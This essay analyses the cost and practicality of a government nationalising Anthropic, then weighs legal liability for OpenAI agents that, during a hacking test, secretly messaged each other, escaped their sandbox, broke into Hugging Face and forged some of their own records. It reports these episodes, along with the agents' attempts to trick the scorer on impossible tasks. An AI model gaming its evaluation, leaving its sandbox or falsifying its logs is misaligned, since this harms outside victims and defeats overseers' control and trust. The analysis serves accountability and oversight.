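The choice of valuation date could matter more than any legal argument. Anthropic's share price ranged from $73.85 to $115.10 in its first seven trading sessions, a difference of about $760 billion in the price of the whole company on the full count of shares.

A government might not need the whole company. It could demand a licence to use the model, or copy the weights and leave everything else alone. The table compares these options with federal spending of $7 trillion a year, roughly the level of 2025. It uses the following assumptions:

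- **Whole company.** The state pays the latest price for every share and adds no premium for control. It gets no discount for the company's cash.
- **Licence.** Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October. Federal agencies buy 5% of that amount, more than five times the share that governments buy now.
- **Secret copy.** The government runs the weights itself and shows them to nobody. Anthropic loses those agency sales for six months, after which downloadable models have caught up.
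- **Copy that leaks.** Anthropic loses half of all its sales for six months. It saves the cost of serving those customers, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates at 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

| What the government obtains | Price | Share of a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| All of Anthropic | $2.2 trillion | 32% |
| All of OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 18% |
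| Licence to use Claude for a year | $4 billion | 0.06% |
| Secret copy of Claude's weights | $2 billion | 0.03% |
| Copy of Claude's weights that leaks | $17 billion | 0.25% |

The last three prices are guesses, and a developer's lawyers would argue for much higher ones. The cost of making such a model is one check on them. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, which is the same order of magnitude as the guesses. Even if they are ten times too low, a copy still costs far less than the company.

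Buying all of Anthropic would cost as much as paying for the licence for more than 500 years, because investors are mainly paying for models that Anthropic has not built yet. A takeover would therefore be a waste of money for a government that wants only today's model. To get future models, a government has to acquire the people, computers and customers that could produce them.

A full purchase would also give the seven founders cash they could use to start a new company. Together they own about 10% of the current one, so at the December price the government would owe them nearly $220 billion.

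#### Two shares without dividends

The government could take control of Anthropic much more cheaply, at least on paper. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the founders' Class F share and the trust's Class T stock carry no economic rights. Together, however, they can elect the entire board. If Congress took only these two classes, the government could choose every director without taking the public's shares.

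The government would say that a share without dividends is worth nothing. The founders would answer that buyers of companies regularly pay extra for control, and that Congress would not take worthless shares. Ordinary shareholders would probably also sue if the price of their own shares collapsed, but courts have often refused to compensate people whose property loses value because the government took someone else's. Courts might be more willing to compensate these shareholders if the new directors ran the company for the government's benefit. Nobody has tested such a scheme, and no one can predict how much a court would award.

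### What the purchase cannot secure

#### The staff

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, according to thezvi's reading of the filing. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and courts do not order people to carry out employment contracts. In 1946 Truman asked Congress for power to draft striking railway workers into the army. The House agreed within hours, but the Senate refused. A modern Congress could in theory draft AI researchers, though that would be a very poor way to get original research from them.

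Researchers could also go straight to a competitor, because California does not enforce agreements that forbid it. Compulsory purchase might encourage them to leave, because a government that bought out their unvested shares would remove a financial reason to stay. The government could offer new bonuses, but they would need to be very large to persuade people who had just received millions to stay.

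jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, describes the likely damage from the perspective of someone who worked on the technical side of one. In the essay's invented scenario, the government forces Anthropic to retrain a model without its refusals, and the work takes twice as long as it should. People stop working late and write memos to protect themselves. Three or four important researchers resign within a month, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors and customers become nervous, so the government guarantees the company's debts and demands board seats and security clearances in return. By the end it controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

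Each step is believable, but the scenario depends on staff and customers having other good laboratories to go to. If the government nationalised the whole industry at once, an American researcher who wanted to stay in the field would have to work for the state, move abroad or find new backers. The same would be partly true if one company had a dominant system. Claude's growing share of the research would also reduce the loss, but Claude is still a long way from replacing the staff. For now, the essay's warning therefore holds if the government seizes one company among several.

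#### The computers

Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it depends on, so a nationalised Anthropic would still be renting computing capacity from other companies, including Elon Musk's SpaceX. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) counts about $321 billion of signed leases that had not yet started. Its cloud contracts include $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. It has also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029 to use SpaceX's chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

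If the state took Anthropic's shares, the company would still be bound by its contracts. Large commercial contracts often let a supplier withdraw when the customer changes hands, and suppliers that compete with Anthropic might be glad to do so. If they stayed, taxpayers would become responsible for the company's bills. About half of Anthropic's spending commitments fall due before the end of 2030, and it must pay for most of its cloud capacity even if it doesn't use it. Its customers, however, mostly pay for what they use and can stop. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, identified this mismatch as a danger for investors, and nationalisation would transfer that danger to the Treasury.

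If the state took only the weights, it would avoid these debts but would need its own computers. Serving customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of the year, so running the current model for a few agencies would be manageable. Most of the rest went on research and training, and the state would need similar computing resources to develop a successor. It could seize machines from Google or SpaceX, but each owner would then go to court for compensation.

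#### Subsidiaries and customers abroad

American law can transfer the shares of an American parent company, and foreign courts will often accept the result. Spain nationalised the Rumasa business group in 1983. In *Williams & Humbert v. W & H Trade Marks* (1986), Britain's highest court accepted that this had given Spain control of companies the group owned. Courts are much less willing to let a foreign state seize property in their own country. American officials would therefore do better to take the parent company than to directly claim its servers in, say, Frankfurt.

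Legal recognition of a takeover does not guarantee that a foreign subsidiary will obey. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker with a Chinese owner, and an Amsterdam court suspended its chief executive. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and the Chinese subsidiary told its staff they need not follow orders from the Netherlands. Carmakers ran short of chips. The Dutch minister suspended his order after seven weeks, but the two halves of the company kept fighting. An American takeover of an AI developer could meet similar resistance if a foreign government thought it needed the model too. Local managers might have the computers and perhaps a working copy of the weights.

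Foreign customers would have less reason to contest the nationalisation and could leave. A German manufacturer that sends its designs to Claude might accept a private American company as its supplier but not the American government. Each departure would reduce the income the government had paid for.

### The first morning

If Congress passed the necessary Act and the government took all of Anthropic's shares, the government would own the weights, code and training records, along with the company's bank accounts, which held over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It would also take on the company's contracts and debts. It could dismiss Dario Amodei immediately, but it could not force other employees to keep working.

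Officials would need the cooperation of the people who hold the passwords, know which safeguards are fragile and can tell a normal fault from a serious one. The obvious solution is to keep the existing managers, as Truman did with the steel companies. Wilson's government also kept most railway managers, at least at first, and about two million railway workers had no other railway to work for. After 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission owned the bomb factories but paid companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide to run them, while the University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos. A similar contract would probably be the best way to keep Anthropic working, and it would leave most daily decisions about Claude with the people who already make them.

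At the handover, tens of thousands of agents would still be working on tasks that Anthropic's staff or customers had set them. Before any of its officials knew what the agents were doing, the government would have to decide whether to let them finish.

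## Responsibility for a decision the AI made on its own

A government that took over a developer would also take over agents that sometimes do things nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though no human had ordered the attack. Philosophers have argued for two decades over whether anyone is to blame for this kind of harm, and the plaintiffs in two lawsuits are now asking California judges to hold OpenAI responsible for the break-in.

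### What happened at OpenAI

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must turn a particular flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The agents reached the internet through flaws in shared software, then got into Hugging Face's systems by using leaked credentials and further flaws.

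Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve by the only method their instructions allowed. They were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes several warnings that its staff had received:

- **26 May.** Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
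- **27 June.** A security alarm went off. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **5 July.** After an outage, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the shared software. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weakness. The tests resumed on 7 July.
- **19 July.** Another alarm led OpenAI to discover, a day later, that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

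By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack by itself. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

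1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. A learning system's behaviour depends on what it has learned, which its makers and users can neither fully control nor fully predict.
3. Such a system can therefore cause a harm that no human controlled or could have foreseen.
4. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
5. So for some harms nobody deserves blame, even though somebody would if a human had done the same thing.

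Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmer did not choose the target, the commander did not order the attack, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths.

OpenAI's experience supports the second premise. When its researchers reviewed old training runs, they found that they had unintentionally rewarded models for solving tasks by breaking into parts of the system the models were not supposed to touch.

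The first premise is weaker, because foresight comes in degrees. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face on 11 July. But by 5 July its staff had strong evidence that agents taking this test could take over software they had no right to control, and they could easily have foreseen that the agents might do the same to someone else's. If responsibility requires foreseeing only the general kind of harm, there is no gap in this case. A gap is still possible when AI causes a new kind of harm.

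Another reply is to trace the harm back to an earlier human decision. A drunk driver may have no real control over the car when it crashes, but we blame the driver for getting into it. Similarly, we can blame OpenAI for restarting the tests. Tracing the harm is harder when many people each made a small decision. Engineers let the agents share software, researchers gave some agents enough computing power to run for days, and on-call staff let a run continue. Each might have acted reasonably given what they knew, so perhaps nobody deserves blame in proportion to the result.

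Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), think that the debate treats several separate problems as one. Besides the gap in blame, they describe cases where the people involved can't explain what the system did, where officials can't explain it to the public, and where the people who ought to prevent harm don't realise that it is their job. OpenAI seems to have had this last problem, since its plans after the breach include clarifying who may pause or end a run when a model misbehaves. That problem is easy to fix, and fixing it before an accident does more good than finding someone to blame afterwards.

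Some philosophers think the worry about responsibility gaps is exaggerated. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding someone responsible includes demanding reasons, criticising and imposing sanctions, and that some of these remain possible with AI. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks when a gap is supposed to arise and why it would matter. If victims are compensated and companies have good reason to be careful, it may not matter much that nobody deserves blame. This argument is fairly persuasive, but it depends on the law making companies pay. It also doesn't address removing the people in charge, since a rich company can pay for the damage and keep them.

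Another danger is that people blame whoever was closest to the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones* compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because a human operator can take the blame and protect the company that built the system. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. At OpenAI the obvious candidate for blame is whoever was on call on 27 June. That person made a bad decision, but had no clear rules for making it and may not have known what colleagues had seen in May.

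### Negligence, and the excuse that the AI acted alone

A court can hold a company liable without finding that anyone deserves moral blame. Hugging Face's most natural claim against OpenAI is negligence. It would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and that this caused a loss that the law compensates.

The evidence of carelessness is strong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failure to act is easier to prove because the company's own records show that staff knew. A group of states, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), accuses OpenAI of never confirming that its test environment was actually isolated.

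OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. California's rules of evidence bar a claimant from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence. But OpenAI was already monitoring some of its coding agents this way before July, so Hugging Face could argue that a reasonable company would have done the same for agents it was testing as hackers.

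OpenAI could reply that it had fixed the weakness it knew about, and that the agents then found one nobody knew about. Its spokesperson also said that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Pointing to the rest of the industry may not help OpenAI much. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though most of the industry did without them. Also, if every laboratory knew about the problem, OpenAI can hardly claim it was unforeseeable.

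The kind of loss is a bigger obstacle to a claim. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income through negligence claims, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Hugging Face's main costs were presumably staff time and repairs. It would need to persuade a court that the intrusion damaged its systems and did not just cost it money. The hospital from the opening example would have a stronger claim if its patients had been physically harmed.

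Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from avoiding liability by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant when somebody else's independent and unexpected act intervened. If a defendant leaves a gun lying around and a stranger commits murder with it, for example, the murder may break the chain of causation. Without AB 316, OpenAI might have argued that its agents' actions broke the chain in the same way.

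AB 316 still lets a defendant present evidence that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The responsibility gap can therefore return as an argument about foreseeability. The statute also refers to harm to "the plaintiff", so OpenAI might argue that it does not fully apply when a state sues over harm to other people.

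### Treating agents like employees

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If courts extended this rule to AI agents, Hugging Face could win without proving that any human at OpenAI had done anything wrong.

OpenAI would say that its agents acted outside the scope of their work. An English judge drew this distinction in 1834, saying that a master is not liable if his servant was "going on a frolic of his own". But an employee can break the rules and still be doing the job. The agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test by cheating, which makes them more like a salesman who lies to close a deal than a driver who takes the company van to the beach. American courts have gone further. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken coastguard sailor returned to his ship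 and opened valves that partly sank the dry dock it was in. The court made the government pay because damage by sailors going to and from a ship is a normal risk of having a ship there. The same reasoning could make OpenAI liable, since agents breaking out of their environment is now a fairly normal risk of hacking tests.

So OpenAI probably could not escape liability by arguing that the AI acted outside the scope of its work. It might by challenging the analogy with an employee, because an employer's liability depends on the employee having committed a legal wrong, and software cannot commit one. Courts can get round this by treating the AI as part of the company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".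 But that case was about advice on a company's own website, which is very different from an attack on a stranger's servers.

### Defective products

Product liability lets a victim recover damages from the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness. In the United States it developed around physical goods, and courts are still working out how far it covers software. Even if it applies to software, OpenAI could easily argue that the attack didn't involve its products as sold. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never sold or intended to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, but in a version without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

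European law is clearer. EU Directive 2024/2853 expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a maker that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for that behaviour. If a case is too technical for the victim to prove, a judge can presume that the product was defective once the victim shows that this is likely. A judge can also presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

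None of this would help Hugging Face, even if the breach were to happen in Europe next year. Only human beings can claim under the directive, and a maker is not liable for a product it never put on the market. If a company sold an agent that disabled a European hospital's server, injured patients could claim, but the hospital could not.

### Dangerous activities

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out must pay for any damage they cause, however careful they were. Blasting with explosives is the usual example. In 1967 a California appeals court put the test-firing of a large rocket motor in this category. Testing an AI's ability to attack computers, with its safeguards switched off, looks quite similar.

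Courts normally apply the rule to physical harm, which again is a problem for Hugging Face. They also ask whether the activity would still be very risky even with reasonable care. OpenAI's long list of security improvements suggests that care would have made a large difference, and in that case negligence is the better claim. But if OpenAI answered a negligence claim by insisting that no reasonable precaution could have stopped the agents, that defense would make its tests look more like the sort of activity this rule covers.

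### Crimes that require intent

A human who did what the agents did would probably go to prison. The main American hacking law applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. The agents knew the attack was outside their task, but the law does not treat them as persons who can commit a crime. It does treat OpenAI's staff as persons, but nobody has produced evidence that any of them wanted the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive says he strongly believes there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

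A company can be guilty of a crime through its employees, but usually only if someone at the company had the required state of mind. Prosecutors can sometimes rely on wilful blindness, in which a person suspects the truth and deliberately avoids finding out. This doctrine does not fit OpenAI well, because its staff investigated the alarms, though not thoroughly enough.

The result could be different if someone died. In 2020 the utility PG&E pleaded guilty in California to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, after its badly maintained equipment started a wildfire. That crime requires gross carelessness but not an intent to kill. The fine was about $3.5 million, and prosecutors did not charge any individuals.

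### Designers, executives and the victim's own mistakes

ExploitGym's designers are also possible defendants. They estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to attack by the intended method. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198. The impossible tasks were therefore a major cause of the trouble. But the designers included them by accident and did not decide how OpenAI would run the agents, so the case against OpenAI is stronger.

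Executives are personally liable for a tort only if they took part in it or directed it, and a chief executive who never heard about the June alarm probably did neither. Under Delaware law, OpenAI's directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most important to the business. If shareholders sued the directors for neglecting this duty, any money recovered would go to OpenAI, not Hugging Face.

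Hugging Face also made mistakes. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes two flaws in Hugging Face's software that the agents exploited. In a negligence case, a California jury could reduce Hugging Face's compensation by its share of the fault.

| Route | OpenAI | Test designers | Executives | Hugging Face as claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Probably careless; would dispute the kind of loss | Weak case | Only for their own decisions | Might lose part of the award for its own flaws |
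| Vicarious liability | Liable if courts accept the analogy | No; the agents were not theirs | No; the company is the employer | Need not prove human carelessness |
| Product liability | Unlikely for a model it never sold | Unlikely | Unlikely; they are not the maker | Excluded in the EU because it is a company |
| Dangerous activities | Possible but untested | No; they did not run the test | Unlikely | Has to show physical harm |
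| Crimes requiring intent | No human intent known | None known | None known | Can report a crime but not prosecute it |

The table has no separate column for the OpenAI staff who set up the test, because the company would normally have to pay for harm caused by their carelessness.

### Making the AI itself liable

Another proposal is to make the AI a legal person, which could own money, take out insurance and be sued. Companies are already legal persons, so the status does not require feelings. A victim could sue the AI without working out which human had made the mistake. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission never proposed it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a person.

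*Of, For, and By the People* (2017), by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, sets out the main objection to making an AI legally liable, which is that people could leave it with the liability while they keep the profits. Some owners already use companies this way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had run over a pedestrian. The taxi's owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with one or two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that the facts the victim had alleged were not enough to make the owner personally liable. An AI company could similarly divide its liability among thousands of agents, each a separate legal person with no money.

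A legislature could require every AI to carry enough insurance and keep its owner liable for the rest. That would protect victims, but the law could impose the same insurance and liability on the owner directly, without creating a new legal person. It would also be hard to decide which system was the legal person. In the Hugging Face attack, it might have been the research model or each of the 700 agents. Most of the agents stopped running on 12 July, and suing or fining them or the model would not have deterred anybody.

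The best argument for legal personhood applies to a future AI that acts for itself and has no owner to sue. OpenAI's agents had an owner worth more than a trillion dollars, so personhood would mainly have let that owner shift the blame to the agents.

### Claims and inquiries so far

Hugging Face is not known to have sued, but state officials and a senator have taken action. A coalition of 15 states was behind the August letter (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena. Senator Hawley opened his inquiry in September.

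LASST, a non-profit law group, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. It argues that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law because the company knew that hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST is trying to get around the lack of intent, but knowing in early July that agents had broken into OpenAI's own software does not mean the company knew they were about to break into Hugging Face's.

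LASST also has to show that it lost something itself. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST relies on the staff time and resources it spent dealing with the incident. That argument has some support, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. But private claimants cannot get damages under the state's Unfair Competition Law, so the most LASST could realistically win on that claim is an order about OpenAI's future conduct.

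California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a much bigger case on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, which is a harm that affects many people. In the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". AB 316 leaves the question of foreseeability open. He also says that OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public but told his investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the state's allegations, and no one has shown that most of the 80 incidents were successful attacks on outsiders.

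The state's account of an incident on 20 September may turn out to be the most damaging, because the incident came after OpenAI had strengthened its security and OpenAI cannot say the problem was new to it. An agent in a training run allegedly got out and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anybody intervened.

The nuisance claim has a precedent in a 2017 ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI could reply that lead paint was in many Californian homes, while its agents harmed a handful of organisations. Bonta answers that future incidents could affect anything that depends on a computer. A court may be reluctant to call a risk a nuisance before it has hurt many people.

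Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the OpenAI Group. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts as one, the two would owe $400,000 together. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 separate actions by the agents, and counting each of those would bring the total to $88 million. Neither amount would be a serious burden for a company of OpenAI's size, and an injunction that restricted its testing would affect it far more.

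California has sued both the developer and the Foundation, which appoints and dismisses the developer's directors. It has not named any executive, but the complaint leaves room for 100 defendants to be identified later, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. Florida went further in a separate case in June, when it sued Sam Altman personally over harm that it says ChatGPT causes to users. Its claims include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land (2026). If that case succeeds, lawyers for future victims of rogue agents will also try to sue executives personally.

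When Bonta filed his suit, no court had ruled on OpenAI's liability for the Hugging Face breach. No penalty for it is publicly known.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

A parliamentary hearing on 6 October examined a second case, which concerns a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's complaint alleges more broadly that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

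Unlike Hugging Face, a health insurance scheme holds information about millions of people who have never dealt with an AI company. If an agent reads a patient's record, the patient may lose no money, so a negligence claim is a poor fit. Since June 2025 Australians have been able to sue for a serious invasion of privacy, but only if it was intentional or reckless. A patient would have to show that somebody at OpenAI knew about the risk and took it without justification. That is harder to show for access in June than in July, because most of the warnings OpenAI has disclosed came at the end of June or later.

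Australian criminal law is slightly better suited to such a case than American law. Under Australia's federal criminal code, prosecutors can establish a company's intent or recklessness by proving that its corporate culture tolerated the offence. In his complaint, Bonta blames OpenAI's culture for the Hugging Face attack, so a similar rule might have helped him. But the code also requires an employee, agent or officer of the company to have carried out the act, and an AI agent is probably not an "agent" in that sense.

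A parliament can ask ministers and officials why outsiders could access a government portal, and they have to answer to voters for what they say. It has much less power over OpenAI, whose staff and records are mostly in California, and it cannot award compensation. The Australian government is a victim, but patients may fairly ask whether it protected their data well enough.

### The evidence needed to assign responsibility

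All of these claims depend on proof, and the developer holds nearly all of it, including the logs that show which agent did what and when. For the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimate that this covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The agents had also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful small-scale forgeries. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found no large-scale tampering, but could not rule out that some agents had edited their records. A company that wants to prove what its agents did needs to keep logs where the agents cannot reach them.

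The models' written reasoning can show why they acted. In this case it established that the agents understood the limits of their task, so OpenAI cannot blame the attack on unclear instructions. But this reasoning may leave out part of what drives a model's behaviour. OpenAI also let the investigators publish only 30 passages word for word and made them paraphrase the others.

A court would also want to know what would have happened if OpenAI had acted differently. Investigators can rerun an AI's situation with one thing changed, which they can't do with a human suspect. OpenAI did this itself and found that agents attacked its infrastructure over 100 times less often when they had the instructions and software that ordinary customers get. That is useful evidence of causation, though OpenAI would say that a test under those conditions no longer measures what a model can do. METR and Redwood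 could not run such experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. A judge could order the company to preserve the model and let an independent expert use it.

The investigation did not cover what the humans knew, which matters more to a negligence claim than what the agents thought. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed in advance to exclude the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. The investigators had six days on site and so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered some of the attackers, to read most of it. They disclosed all of this, and admitted they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

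The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR called for investigations into root causes, including the training that produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the company. If the company decides whether to grant that access, the worst cases may be the least likely to be investigated. Aviation has a better arrangement, in which the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a plane crash without the airline's consent. By law, its conclusions cannot be used in a damages suit, which gives people a reason to be frank with it. Victims collect evidence for their own claims through the courts.

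Bonta can already subpoena evidence, but he complains that OpenAI has responded mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. He may get more through his lawsuit, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over internal records and make its staff testify under oath. Those records could show who knew about the agents before 11 July and who could have stopped them.

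## Who answers once the state uses, directs or owns the system

If the federal government owned OpenAI, a judge would probably dismiss California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach at the start, because a state cannot fine the federal government unless Congress allows it. This rule, called sovereign immunity, would also make things harder for the hospital in the opening case. But a government owes the public things that a private owner does not, such as respect for free speech and access to records.

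### Suing the United States

Congress gave broad but incomplete consent to suits against the United States in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. People can claim money for harm that a federal employee negligently or wrongfully caused at work, if a private person would have to pay under local law. The claimant must first ask the agency for a specific sum, normally within two years, and can sue if the agency refuses or takes longer than six months. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The Treasury pays nearly all awards from a general fund, so the agency that caused the harm rarely pays from its own budget.

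The Act is a poor fit for AI because a software agent is not a federal employee. The hospital would have to find a person whose carelessness led to the harm, such as an official who gave the agent too broad a task or ignored an alarm. It could not argue that the activity was so dangerous that the government should pay regardless of fault. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a sonic boom from military jets on a training flight had damaged property in North Carolina, and the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay without proof of negligence. If every official acted reasonably, the responsibility gap that philosophers describe would leave the hospital without compensation under the Act.

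The hospital generally could not sue the careless official either. Since 1988 the United States has replaced federal employees as the defendant when someone sues them for ordinary negligence at work. The employee stays immune even if one of the Act's exceptions then defeats the claim against the government.

#### Policy choices

The most important exception covers "discretionary functions". Courts first ask whether a law or binding policy required the employee to take a specific action. If it did, an employee who disobeyed had no discretion, and the exception does not apply. If the employee had a choice, courts ask whether that kind of choice involves weighing public policy concerns, such as cost against security. If it does, the government is immune even if the employee chose badly.

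In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine. The Supreme Court let his family sue because they alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), federal regulators were closely involved in running a failing Texas savings bank. A shareholder blamed them for the bank's losses, but the Court held that even their day-to-day decisions could qualify as policy choices. A government that directed an AI developer from behind the scenes could rely on *Gaubert*.

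The decision to search government networks with AI agents is clearly a policy choice, and the amount an agency spends on monitoring them probably is too. The hospital would have a stronger case if the agency had a firm rule that staff must confine every agent to a list of approved networks, and someone had failed to do so. Unfortunately, this makes an agency with strict safety rules easier to sue than one with vague rules. Congress could remove the incentive to write vague rules by putting strict ones in a statute.

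It is less clear how the exception applies to the agent's own decision to leave the government's networks. The government would argue that everything followed from its protected decision to use the agent. The hospital could reply that the exception covers the discretion of agencies and employees, and that nobody at the agency had weighed any policy before the agent acted. The hospital's reading fits the wording better, but it would still need to identify a negligent employee. The government would answer that how closely to supervise agents is a policy choice. No court is known to have ruled on this.

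#### Combat and foreign victims

The government also keeps its immunity for claims that arise from the armed forces' combatant activities in time of war. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes*, which had the highly automated Aegis air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A federal appeals court in California dismissed the families' claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), even though Congress had not declared war. The hospital would face the same immunity if the agent had been attacking an enemy's network during a war, but a routine search of the government's own systems is not combat.

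A hospital in Germany would have no claim under the Act, because Congress excluded injuries suffered abroad. Victims have a better starting point in Australia, where the Judiciary Act of 1903 puts the federal government, as nearly as possible, in the same legal position as a private party in a lawsuit. Australian courts are still reluctant to find negligence in a policy decision.

### Contractors that follow instructions

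A developer does not gain the government's immunity by working for the government. The Supreme Court confirmed this on 25 February 2026 in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (reproduced on FindLaw). GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado for the federal government. Its rules required detainees to clean common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them $1 a day for other work. When detainees sued, GEO argued that it shared the government's immunity because its contract had authorised these rules.

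GEO relied on *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), in which a contractor had built dikes on the Missouri River for the government and the river had washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The contractor was not liable, because the government had the power to authorise the work and the contractor had done only what the government authorised. In *Menocal* the Court held that this is a defence, which a company must prove, and not an immunity from being sued. A company that loses the argument before trial therefore cannot appeal until the trial court has finished with the case. The hospital would then have a chance to obtain the developer's internal records and question its staff without years of delay.

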